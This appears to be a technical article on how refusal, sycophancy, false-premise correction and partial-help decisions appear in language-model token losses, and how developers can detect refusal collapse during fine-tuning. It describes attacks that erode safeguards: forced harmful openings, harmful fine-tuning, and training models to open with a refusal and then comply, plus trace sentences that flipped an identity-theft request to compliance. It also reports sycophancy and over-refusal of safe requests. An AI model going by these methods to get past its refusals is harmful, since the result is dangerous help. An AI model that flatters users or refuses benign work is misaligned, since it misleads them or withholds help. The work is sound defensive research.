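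Researchers could test whether a caveat weakens the rest of an answer by making the model continue from one, as Qi and colleagues did with refusal openings, and rating what follows. None of the studies discussed here does this.

Hedges can also occur throughout an answer. Suppose a 300-token reference has ten places where the model chooses between a cautious word such as "may" and a confident one such as "will", and fine-tuning lowers the probability of the cautious word from 0.8 to 0.2 at each. The loss rises by 1.39 nats at each place, or 13.9 in total, which adds 0.046 to the average. That is almost five times the effect of a reversed refusal, so the change is easier to see in the average. But a developer still can't tell from the average alone that the model has become overconfident.

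Teacher forcing probably shrinks the effect too. By the tenth hedge, the context already contains nine, so even a model that would not have hedged on its own may predict another.

### Correcting a false premise

People often ask questions that take something false for granted. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of such questions, defines a presupposition as something the speaker expects everyone in the conversation to already accept. When a presupposition is false, no direct answer is right, so the fitting reply is to deny the presupposition.

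For example, a user might ask for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. If the reference response begins "Actually, the prize was not for relativity", the first word commits the response to a correction, much as "I can't" commits it to a refusal.

A reference that accepts the false premise might begin "Einstein opened his speech by". No single word settles whether the response accepts the premise, because the model could still correct the user in the next sentence. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of starting a correction at each of 100 points along this reference. Its chance of never correcting the user is then about 5%. Its total loss is 3.0 nats higher than that of a model that never corrects anyone, but the difference is spread across the 100 points, at about 0.03 nats each. Averaged over 300 tokens,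 the extra loss is as small as that from a reversed refusal, and giving one token more weight won't recover it.

Models differ greatly in how often they correct users. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that a GPT model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. About a third of the Llama model's answers were too imprecise to count as either rejecting or accepting the claim, so the outcome isn't always binary. Correction also depends on the type of mistake. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests models on images, reports average correction scores of about 0.56 for mistakes about what something is and 0.15 for mistakes about where it is. When the mistake was about location, the models often answered the main question without correcting it.

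The same model may correct a claim in one setting and accept it in another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside an ordinary task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of them alone and 10.0% inside a task. The least affected model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

These figures probably overstate how often a single request fails. Each claim had up to ten task versions, and the paper reports how many tries it took to get an acceptance, so a claim may have counted as a failure if the model accepted it just once. The tasks also discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that didn't challenge a claim was partly following instructions.

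Chen and colleagues argue that the model's acceptance of a false claim is determined before it writes anything. They took 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were stated alone but accepted when they were part of a task, and compared its activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations for the two kinds of prompt separated most clearly in the middle layers. But every accepted claim was inside a longer task prompt, so the separation may simply reflect the difference between the prompts.

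Their intervention is better evidence, because adding the average difference between the two groups to the model's activations raised its correction rate on the task versions from 0% to 58.2%. In an ablation, the same method reached 50%, while a random direction reached 10%. But they added the difference at every step of the response, so the experiment doesn't show at which token the model commits to accepting the claim.

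### When the model answers just as fluently

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) asked five small open models 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises, all from CREPE. For each answer, he recorded the mean log-probability of its tokens, which with the sign reversed is the token-averaged loss with the model's own answer as the reference. He also recorded the entropy at the first token, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible first tokens.

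Classifiers trained on both measures distinguished false premises from sound ones little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58), while classifiers trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.69 to 0.73.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers still failed with first-token entropy, which isn't an average over the response. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly contested none of 120 false premises. If it treated these questions the same way as questions with true premises, its answers contained no decision for any loss, averaged or not, to register.

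However, *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) found that models were more uncertain when they gave false answers to false-premise questions, even though they could state the right fact when asked directly. Wagner also found that the confidence measures worked well on questions about invented countries, with an AUROC of 0.90 for one model. The averaged loss may therefore register a false premise only when the premise makes the model uncertain.

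Telling a model to look for false assumptions doesn't solve the problem. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Such a model would probably have a lower loss on a validation set made up entirely of corrections, so the set also needs questions with sound premises.

Phrases such as "I don't know" more clearly mark abstention, where the model declines to answer because it can't determine the answer. On another benchmark, the same confidence measures separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. Activations reached 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the question's text reached 0.87, so much of that success may come from how the questions were worded. Wagner doesn't resample answers token by token, so the results don't show where in a response the decision to abstain occurs.

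### Agreeing with the user

A model's decision whether to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, can come after the opening of its reply and still be easy to find. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 asks the model for its view. The reply can begin "I think 18-12 =" either way, and the next number shows whether the model agrees. The paper labels opening praise such as "That's a truly insightful question" separately, since a model can flatter the user and still be right.

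In a ten-token reply, lowering the probability of the correct number from 0.95 to 0.05 adds 0.29 nats to the average loss, a change that is still easy to see.

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) use an even shorter response in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They end each prompt with "My answer is" and compare the probabilities of four letters, so the response is by design a single token that gives the decision. One model followed the wrong answer of supposed experts 96% of the time. But their token-level analysis covers the words of the prompt, so it doesn't show where in a full paragraph a model would start agreeing.

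Longer replies are also harder to label, because the label depends on both the opening and the rest of the reply. Under the judging instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), "I understand why you might think that" is not sycophantic if a correction follows. If a reply begins "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong, the judge may still call it sycophantic, because the explicit agreement is misleading.

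### Decisions inside a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or trace, before its answer, and it can decide to refuse at any point. To measure the trace's effect, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sampled five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers after each trace. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation of the StrongREJECT scores averaged 0.212 among all answers to a prompt and 0.108 among answers that shared a trace. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding averages were 0.045 and 0.003.

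Part of that drop may come from the small groups. An outcome with a 5% chance rarely appears among five answers, and this alone would roughly halve the average standard deviation. But it can't explain the clearest cases, such as a request for help with identity theft, where the distilled Llama model complied in all ten completions after two of its traces and refused in all ten after the other three.

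The researchers then chose 32 prompts per model on which the reasoning trace seemed to decide the outcome. After each sentence of the trace, they resampled ten completions and scored them for compliance. The mean score shows whether the model is leaning toward refusal or compliance, and it approximates the probability of compliance when each completion either refuses outright or complies fully. The spread of scores fell sharply early in the trace in the distilled Llama model, often after one sentence, but fell gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

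Forcing the first sentence of the trace gave more direct evidence. On the identity theft prompt, starting the trace with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to a mean compliance score of 0.98 over 15 completions. When the trace started with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00.

The paper gives results for 28 forced sentences across six prompts. For 16 of them, the mean score was within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. The other 12 ranged from 0.11 to 0.87, so the first sentence often largely determined whether the model refused or complied, but in many cases it did not. Sentences that described someone else's request usually led to refusal, while those that presented the task as the model's own more often led to compliance. But "I'm trying to help this user" led to refusal every time on one prompt, so we can't identify the decision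 from a fixed list of words.

These prompts were deliberately unusual, so the results don't show how often the first sentence decides the outcome in general. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training, so its more gradual pattern may not come from reasoning training alone.

The evidence on sycophancy in reasoning models is less consistent. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for sentences in the reasoning trace that reduced the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points when users had suggested a wrong answer. For the distilled Llama model, these sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the trace. At least one appeared in 87% of the traces that ended in agreement with the user.

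The 1,462 such sentences are hard to reconcile with a single early commitment. Only about 140 traces contained a large shift in either direction, so those traces must have averaged more than ten large drops each. Since the share of correct answers can't fall below zero, it would have to recover between drops. Either the models' likely answers changed repeatedly, or the estimates, based on 20 completions per position, were noisy.

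### What a long trace does to the average

If the loss includes the reasoning trace, the dilution is much greater. Suppose a 300-token refusal follows a 3,000-token trace, and one token near the start determines the outcome. Lowering that token's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 adds 2.94/3,300, or about 0.0009 nats, to the average loss, which is one-eleventh of what it would add without the trace.

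A developer could leave the trace out of the loss and score only the final answer, which would average the loss over fewer tokens. But teacher forcing still supplies the reference trace as context. If that trace concludes that the model must refuse, "I can't" is easy to predict, even for a model whose own trace would have led it to comply. The near-zero spread in GPT-OSS-20B's answers after a fixed trace suggests how strong this effect could be. The minimum loss of 2.94 nats no longer applies either, because the tokens that determine the decision are excluded from the loss.

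### Partial help and safe completions

Some responses neither refuse nor fully comply. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. Supervised examples teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two other models then score the finished response for helpfulness h and safety s, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is

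$$r=h\cdot s$$

A detailed answer that clearly violates the policy earns 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it earns little. Safe general advice with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6.

In a controlled comparison of a safe-completion model with a model trained to refuse, human reviewers rated the responses about equally safe (90% versus 87%). They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

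With this kind of training, the opening tells us less about what the user gets. When someone asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, GPT-5 first apologized that it couldn't help with detailed instructions, then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A detector that looks only at the opening would classify this as a refusal. OpenAI's helpfulness scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to general safety advice and 3 to concrete alternatives, and the same apology could introduce any of them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also treats the decision to refuse separately from the rest of the response. It preserves that decision and steers the rest towards explanations and alternatives.

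Safe and unsafe help may differ only in their level of detail. "A thin strip of metal can release some padlocks" is general, but adding dimensions and a sequence of steps turns it into usable instructions. In such cases, decision tokens can't be separated from content tokens, because the content determines how much the model has complied.

The main obstacle here is interpreting a change in the loss, rather than averaging. If fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.5 nats at each of 40 tokens in a cautious 300-token answer, the average would rise by 0.067 nats, which a developer might well notice. But someone would have to read or grade the responses to know whether they had become more dangerous.

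The reward may also spread the training signal further into the response. In Young's analysis, a token contributes to the harm gradient only if it can still change the expected harm. Under a graded safety score, a dangerous detail near the end can lower the reward, so late tokens should still contribute. Yuan and colleagues don't report gradients or losses by position, so their results can't confirm this.

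### When the opening and the outcome differ

*No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be fine-tuned to open with a refusal and then comply, so the opening of a response does not prove whether the model complies.

The probability of a particular opening can also be a poor guide to how often a model refuses. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the cut-offs that best separated refused prompts from answered ones were predicted log-probabilities for "I can't" of about −26 to −28 nats. That is less than one chance in a hundred billion, even though most of the model's refusals began with those words. The scored text or prompt format may have differed from what the model used when it wrote its responses. A developer who read these probabilities as refusal rates would conclude that the model almost never refused.

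The table compares the behaviours, with "evidence" referring to where the decision sits.

| Behaviour | Where the decision sits | Strength of the evidence | Does averaging hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal in a chat model | Mostly in the opening | Strong: forced openings change the outcome | Yes, in long responses or mixed validation sets |
| Caveat before an answer | In the opening, if the caveat affects the rest | Weak: no forced-caveat test | Yes, though the help given may not change |
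| Hedging throughout | Across many small choices of wording | Weak: illustrative arithmetic only | Less, but it resembles a change of style |
| Correcting a false premise | Probably where the correction begins | Weak: no token-by-token resampling | Yes, in a long response |
| Accepting a false premise | No marker token | Moderate that answers stay fluent, weak on position | Yes, and weighting one token can't recover it |
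| Abstaining | Probably at a phrase such as "I don't know" | Weak on position | Yes in long responses, hardly in short ones |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer, in a short reply | At the answer itself | Strong, because the format puts it there | Hardly |
| Refusal in the distilled Llama-8B reasoning model | Often in the first sentence of the trace | Moderate: forced sentences, but selected prompts | Yes, severely; scoring only the answer may miss it |
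| Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B | Spread along the trace | Moderate: resampling on selected prompts | Yes, severely; scoring only the answer may miss it |
| Partial help and safe completions | Throughout the content | Weak: ratings of whole responses | Not necessarily, but the change is hard to interpret |

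## Which measurements do register the decision?

A reversed refusal barely changes the average loss over 300 tokens, but it still shows up in the losses of individual tokens. The easiest remedy is to look at those losses separately. Other methods take more work but come closer to measuring how often the model refuses, which is what developers want to know.

### Loss by position

For each position t, developers can average the loss over responses but not over tokens:

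$$L_t=-\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_i\log p(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t})$$

The sum covers the $N_t$ reference responses that have at least $t$ tokens. The training library already computes every term, so this needs nothing beyond the usual validation run. If every refusal reverses as in the earlier examples, the loss at the decision token's position rises by the full 2.94 nats.

Developers should plot the refusing and complying reference responses separately. When a model stops refusing, the loss rises on openings that refuse and falls on openings that comply, so a combined curve could stay level. Within each plot, the token that marks the decision also has to be at the same position in every reference. The fragment that turns "can" into "can't" is the third token of "I can't" but the eighth of "I'm sorry, but I can't", so a set with both wordings splits the rise in loss between two positions.

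A single number is easier to track than a curve, and perplexity over a chosen set of tokens K provides one:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_K=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this idea for long documents in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, where they computed perplexity only over tokens that a model predicts much better when it can see the distant context. Their work doesn't concern refusals, and the set of scored tokens K would have to include the decision tokens to measure those. If K contains only the one decision token in each refusal, a fall in that token's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 raises the perplexity from 1.05 to 20.

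### The same loss with opposite outcomes

Measuring the loss only on the opening tokens removes the dilution, but the loss still depends on how the reference response words its refusal. In the following illustration, fine-tuning lowers the probability of "I can't" from 0.60 to 0.05 in two different ways.

| | Before | New wording | Refusal collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I can't" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
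| Probability of "I'm sorry" | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Probability of openings that comply | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Loss on "I can't" (nats) | 0.51 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| KL divergence from the starting model (nats) | 0 | 0.76 | 2.10 |
| Refusal-opening probability | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Log-odds of refusing over complying | 2.4 | 2.6 | −2.6 |

The loss on "I can't" depends only on the probability of those words. It rises by 2.48 nats whether the model has almost stopped refusing or still refuses but now opens with an apology.

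The losses at individual tokens can help distinguish the new wording from the collapse. Both refusals begin with "I". If the complying openings don't, the new wording leaves the loss at "I" almost unchanged and adds 2.50 nats at the next token, while the collapse adds 2.58 nats at "I" and slightly lowers the loss at the next token. But if the new refusals began with "Sorry" instead, the loss at the first token would rise in both cases.

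### KL divergence from the starting model

At position t, with $c_t$ standing for the prompt and the preceding response tokens, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model is

$$D_t=\sum_v p_{\text{new}}(v\mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(v\mid c_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(v\mid c_t)}$$

Measuring this divergence takes little extra compute and storage if developers check only a few positions. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as a training penalty at the first response token of eight harmful requests. They store the starting model's distributions once and reuse them throughout training. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each stored distribution takes about half a megabyte.

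KL divergence measures how far the predictions have moved, but not in which direction. If a model initially refuses half the time, and always opens refusals with "I" and other responses with "Here", the divergence at the first token is 0.49 nats whether the refusal rate falls to 5% or rises to 95%.

Measuring only the first token can also miss the change. A model could switch from "I can't" to "I can show you" with no divergence until the third token. In the table's new-wording case, the divergence at the first token is below 0.001 nats, and nearly all of the 0.76 comes from the choice after "I".

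### Refusal-opening probability

The refusal-opening probability separates a change of wording from a change of decision. If O is the set of refusal openings and $o_k$ is the kth token of an opening o, the total for a prompt x is

$$R(x)=\sum_{o\in O}\ \prod_{k}p(o_k\mid x,\,o_{<k})$$

No opening in the set should be the beginning of another. The probability of "I can't" already includes the probability of "I can't help", so counting both could push the total above 1.

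This measurement requires no text generation. The model processes each prompt once and then scores the openings. Scoring 22 four-token openings for each of 300 prompts takes about 26,000 extra tokens, compared with 600,000 for sampling ten 200-token responses per prompt.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers and measured the total for 22 hand-checked refusal openings on 48 other harmful requests. The total fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. The fine-tuned models had an average harmfulness rate of 95% on three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, so this was a collapse in refusal large enough for the measure to register clearly.

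It is less reliable for ranking models that still refuse. The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of which was also trained on refusals during the harmful fine-tuning.

| Version | Refusal-opening probability | Mean harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 21.5% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.05 | 95.8% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with extra refusal training | 0.59 | 14.6% |

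The third version has a much lower refusal-opening probability than the original but gives fewer harmful responses. The probabilities and the harmfulness rates come from different requests, which may explain part of the mismatch. The third version may also open some refusals with words outside the list, or be more likely to finish a refusal it starts.

### How well does an opening predict a refusal?

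Researchers often test such a score with the AUROC, the share of refused-answered pairs in which the refused prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two answered prompts score 0.3 and 0.1. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The two figures given earlier for "I can't" from *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* measure different things. About 88% of the model's refusals use that wording, but its probability has an AUROC of only 0.764 for predicting which prompts the model will refuse.

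The 12% of refusals that don't begin with "I can't" are too few to explain the low AUROC on their own. Even if they scored below every answered prompt, the AUROC would still be 0.88 if all the other refusals scored above every answered prompt. For the AUROC to fall to 0.764, those other refusals must score below the answered prompt in at least 13% of comparisons, assuming the 88% also holds in the sample used for the AUROC. The possible mismatch in prompt format mentioned earlier could have disturbed the ranking.

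The first-token figures from Epifantsev and colleagues look much better. For Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of refusals begin with "I" and 98.3% of other responses don't. If we treat an opening "I" as a yes-or-no score for refusal, its AUROC is the average of these two rates, or 0.989. But this score uses the token the model wrote, whereas the probability of "I can't" is a prediction from the prompt alone. The result makes "I" a sensible token to watch on those questions, but it doesn't show how well the probability of "I" predicts refusals.

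A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a score can track changes between checkpoints, because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks prompts within one model. If fine-tuning halved every refusal-opening probability, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same.

### Refusal openings that lead to harmful answers

The probability of opening with a refusal can stay high even when most responses become harmful. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different set of 300 examples, which paired harmful coding requests with compliant answers. They then grouped 110 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, by the probability of a refusal opening.

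| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Opened with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

The share of harmful responses fell as the initial refusal probability rose, but it was still more than two-thirds in the group with the highest probabilities. A developer who checked only the openings might think the model was mostly safe, because the initial refusal probability was above 0.6 for 100 of the 110 requests.

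Kazdan and colleagues also showed that training can weaken the link Qi and colleagues found between the opening of a response and the rest of it. Developers therefore need to check after fine-tuning that responses that open with a refusal still go on to refuse.

### Log-odds between refusing and complying

The refusal-opening probability doesn't distinguish between openings that comply and openings that are missing from the list. A second list, of openings that comply, helps to separate them. If C(x) is the total probability of that list, the log-odds are

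$$\log\frac{R(x)}{C(x)}$$

A positive value means refusing openings are more probable than complying ones. Adding a second list of similar length roughly doubles the compute needed to score complete openings. If each list contains only first tokens, one pass over the prompt is enough to score both.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use the first-token version. They compute it from the logits $z_v$ of a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ and a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$:

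$$\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}e^{z_r}-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}e^{z_c}$$

Softmax divides both sums by the same total, which cancels when we subtract their logarithms. At the model's output, this formula therefore gives the log of the ratio of the total probability of the refusal tokens to that of the compliance tokens.

Log-odds are especially useful when failures to refuse are still rare. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and its probability of refusing falls from 0.999 to 0.99. The loss at the decision token barely changes, but the log-odds of refusing fall from 6.9 to 4.6. A hundred sampled responses would contain 0.1 failures on average before the change and one after it, too few to distinguish the two reliably.

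The same sensitivity can cause false alarms. If the log-odds of refusal rise from −12 to −6, the model is still almost certain to comply, much as it was on Wang and colleagues' 658 reworded instructions. A smaller change, from 6.9 to 4.6, makes failures to refuse ten times as common.

Log-odds can also mislead when the refusal and compliance lists together miss most of the ways the model begins its responses. If refusal openings have a total probability of 0.02 and compliance openings 0.001, the log-odds are 3.0, although nearly 98% of responses begin with something else. Developers should therefore also report R(x) + C(x), the combined probability of both lists. Stock phrases such as "Sure" and "Here is" may begin very few of the model's responses. On the hazardous-knowledge questions that Epifantsev and colleagues used, the most common first tokens of Llama's other responses were "The"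 (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%).

### Does the log-odds score measure refusal specifically?

A change in log-odds might reflect a general change in the model's logits that has little to do with refusal. To test this, Weng and colleagues examined the two vectors that each transformer layer adds to the model's activations, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network (the MLP). They measured how much more each vector raised the log-odds on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

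They then repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies in place of the refusal words. In base models, the MLPs' positive contributions towards refusal words were 1.10 times the median for the controls. After post-training, the ratio was 4.20, and it had risen in all 18 pairs of models. A general change in the logits is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but this comparison doesn't show whether the score predicts refusals.

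Evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment on 100 harmless requests. The team replaced some attention outputs with those from matching harmful requests, which raised the log-odds. They then kept the replacements but restored the original MLP outputs in some later layers.

| Model | Refusals before | After replacing attention outputs | After also restoring MLP outputs | Share of the log-odds increase removed by restoring |
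|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

For the first two models, refusals rise and fall with the log-odds, but not in proportion. Restoring the MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B removes 65% of the log-odds increase and 25 of the 28 extra refusals. For Qwen3.5-9B, the log-odds rise but the number of refusals doesn't. Log-odds are therefore useful for detecting that something has changed, but developers still need to sample responses to find out how much the behaviour has changed.

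The size of the score also depends on the words in the lists. On Qwen3-8B, the MLPs' contributions to the gap between harmful and harmless requests add up to 16.7 with the researchers' main lists, and to 7.2 with lists of eight words each, chosen from the model's own responses. Some words in the eight-word lists, such as "request" and "provide", appear early in refusals but seldom begin one, so they contribute little when the score covers only the first token. Developers therefore have to use the same lists for every checkpoint.

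### Sampling responses and judging them

The most direct measurement is to let the model respond and count the refusals. With n prompts and m sampled responses to each, the refusal rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}J(x_i,\,y_{ij})$$

J is 1 if a judge labels the response a refusal and 0 otherwise. This option also takes the most work. With ten responses to each of 300 prompts, the judge has to label 3,000 responses. The judge is usually another language model, and toolkits such as *SDialog* include a refusal judge.

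The result depends on what the judge counts as a refusal. The rubric in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* has four types of refusal, including selective ones, and five types of compliance. A language model and human reviewers agreed on 100 responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.934, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Weng and colleagues used a judge that labels a response harmful if it contains actionable instructions for illegal or immoral activities, even alongside a partial refusal. A response that declines one part of a request and answers another could be a refusal under the first rubric and harmful under the second.

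Incoherent responses need their own label. Tian and colleagues quote a fine-tuned Mistral model that repeatedly wrote "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that that that that that". A detector that checks how a response opens would probably count this as a refusal. Their judge first sets aside empty, truncated, repetitive and unrelated responses. It then scores each remaining response three times for harm on a scale of 1 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as harmful. If a response opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content, the score depends on the later content.

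Unusable responses count as not harmful in the harmfulness rate, so a model can seem safer because it has stopped producing sensible text. Developers should report the share of unusable responses alongside that rate.

After harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues' five models had an average harmfulness rate of 95%, but the judge also labelled 59% of their responses to safe requests as full refusals, up from 4% for the original models. It would be strange for the same training to make a model comply with dangerous requests and refuse safe ones. A manual check agreed with every harmfulness label in a random half of the responses, but it didn't cover the labels for safe requests. In a case like this, someone should read the responses to safe requests before drawing conclusions from the refusal rate.

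Ruling out rare failures also takes many samples. If none of 300 independent responses fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no failures.

### A procedure for checkpoints

No measurement is reliable and also uses little compute, so it makes sense to run the low-compute ones at every checkpoint and check their results against sampled responses.

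**The prompts should be chosen and fixed before training.** A reasonable starting set has 100 harmful requests, 100 borderline ones and 100 clearly benign ones. Borderline requests can come from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The benign requests would show whether the model has learned to refuse everything. None of the prompts should appear in the training data, even reworded.

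**Collect the openings from the model itself.** Developers can sample responses to a separate set of calibration prompts, label them with the judge and count how they begin. Weng and colleagues did this with 292 responses from each of three models, of which about 80 per model were refusals. They removed every calibration prompt that also appeared in their tests, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. They then scored each token v found among the first eight tokens of a response:

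$$s(v)=\log\frac{n_R+0.5}{N_R-n_R+0.5}-\log\frac{n_C+0.5}{N_C-n_C+0.5}$$

Here $n_R$ of the $N_R$ refusals and $n_C$ of the $N_C$ complying responses contain the token. Adding 0.5 keeps the score finite when a count is zero. For example, a token in 70 of 81 refusals and 4 of 208 complying responses scores 5.6. Scoring whole openings, such as "I can't" and "I can show", with the same formula would avoid the problem of words that rarely come first.

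Developers can check refusal-opening probabilities against sampled responses by grouping the calibration prompts by probability and comparing each group with its sampled refusal rate. If the model refuses about 80% of the time when the probability is 0.8, the probability is well calibrated. They should repeat the comparison after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model may refuse in different words or continue a refusal opening with a harmful answer.

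Most refusals can disappear within six updates, so it helps to save a checkpoint after each of the first few. At each checkpoint, developers can record three measurements that take little compute: the refusal-opening probability, the log-odds and the total probability covered by both lists. They can record these separately for each of the three groups of prompts.

The measurement has to start where the visible answer starts. Even with reasoning turned off, the template for Qwen3 models inserts an empty reasoning block after the marker that opens the model's turn, so a score taken directly after that marker measures how well the model predicts the block rather than the first word of the answer. For models that reason first, the result also depends on the reasoning trace, so developers need to sample several traces for each prompt.

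**Sample responses when something moves, and at the end in any case.** The table suggests how to read the combinations on harmful prompts.

| Refusal-opening probability | Sampled responses | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still refuse | New wording | Add the new openings to the list |
| Falls | Comply | The model has stopped refusing | Stop, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
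| Stays high | Become harmful | Refusal openings no longer lead to refusals | Rely on judged responses |
| Stays high | Still refuse | No clear change on harmful prompts | Check the benign prompts for new refusals |

**The differences need error bars.** Ten responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about how the model treats harmful requests in general. Suppose a model always refuses 50 of 100 prompts and never refuses the other 50. If we sample ten responses to each prompt and treat all 1,000 as independent, the standard error of the refusal rate is 1.6 percentage points. The correct figure is 5 points, because only the 100 prompts are independent.

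The bootstrap takes this into account if it resamples prompts instead of responses. Developers draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the responses to each prompt together. They recompute the refusal rate, repeat the process thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the results as an approximate confidence interval. To compare two checkpoints, they should again pair the results by drawing the same prompts for both and computing the difference in refusal rate each time.

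## Does giving decision tokens more weight in training help?

A developer can counter the dilution of a decision token by multiplying its loss by a larger factor than the others:

$$L_w=-\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\sum_t w_t}$$

If every weight is 1, the weighted loss is the same as the token-averaged loss. Each weight also multiplies its token's gradient, so a weight of 10 makes a decision token's gradient ten times as large relative to the others. The same weights could be used in a preference loss, which compares two responses.

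Whether more weight helps depends on whether the developer wants to teach a refusal or preserve one. To teach a refusal, a developer trains on reference responses that refuse, and extra weight on the token that turns "can" into "can't" should speed up learning. A developer who wants to preserve a refusal while training on something else usually has no refusals in the data. The reference responses begin with a summary, a database query or, at worst, a harmful answer, and the damage to the refusal comes from the gradients at those openings. More weight there would make the damage worse, so the developer has to reduce the weight or add a penalty for changes in the model's predictions.

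### Teaching a refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, derive the weights from two models. Their method, W-DOOR, trains a model to refuse even when the context already contains the start of a harmful answer. Each token of the refusal gets the weight

$$w_t=\left(\frac{p_{\text{DPO}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

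where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a reference model and $p_{\text{DPO}}$ from a model that DPO has trained to prefer refusals. A token that DPO made much more probable is presumably important for refusing.

With τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, the weights are small. If the DPO model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.90 after a harmful opening and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 but the weight is only 2.5. A weight of 10 would require a ratio of 100,000.

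The complete loss also lowers the probability of harmful answers and includes ordinary training on 400 harmless examples. DOOR is the version without token weights. The table compares both versions with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with plain supervised training on the same kind of refusals. Its first three rows give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Original | Supervised training | DOOR | W-DOOR |
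|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful openings | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| XSTest questions refused | 40.9% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

Nearly all the improvement against forced openings came from the training examples. Giving decision tokens more weight improved the result by another 2.1 percentage points. On gradual conversations, the 4.2-point gain amounts to about four of roughly 100 conversations, although Gemma-2-2B improved more, from 52.5% to 34.7%.

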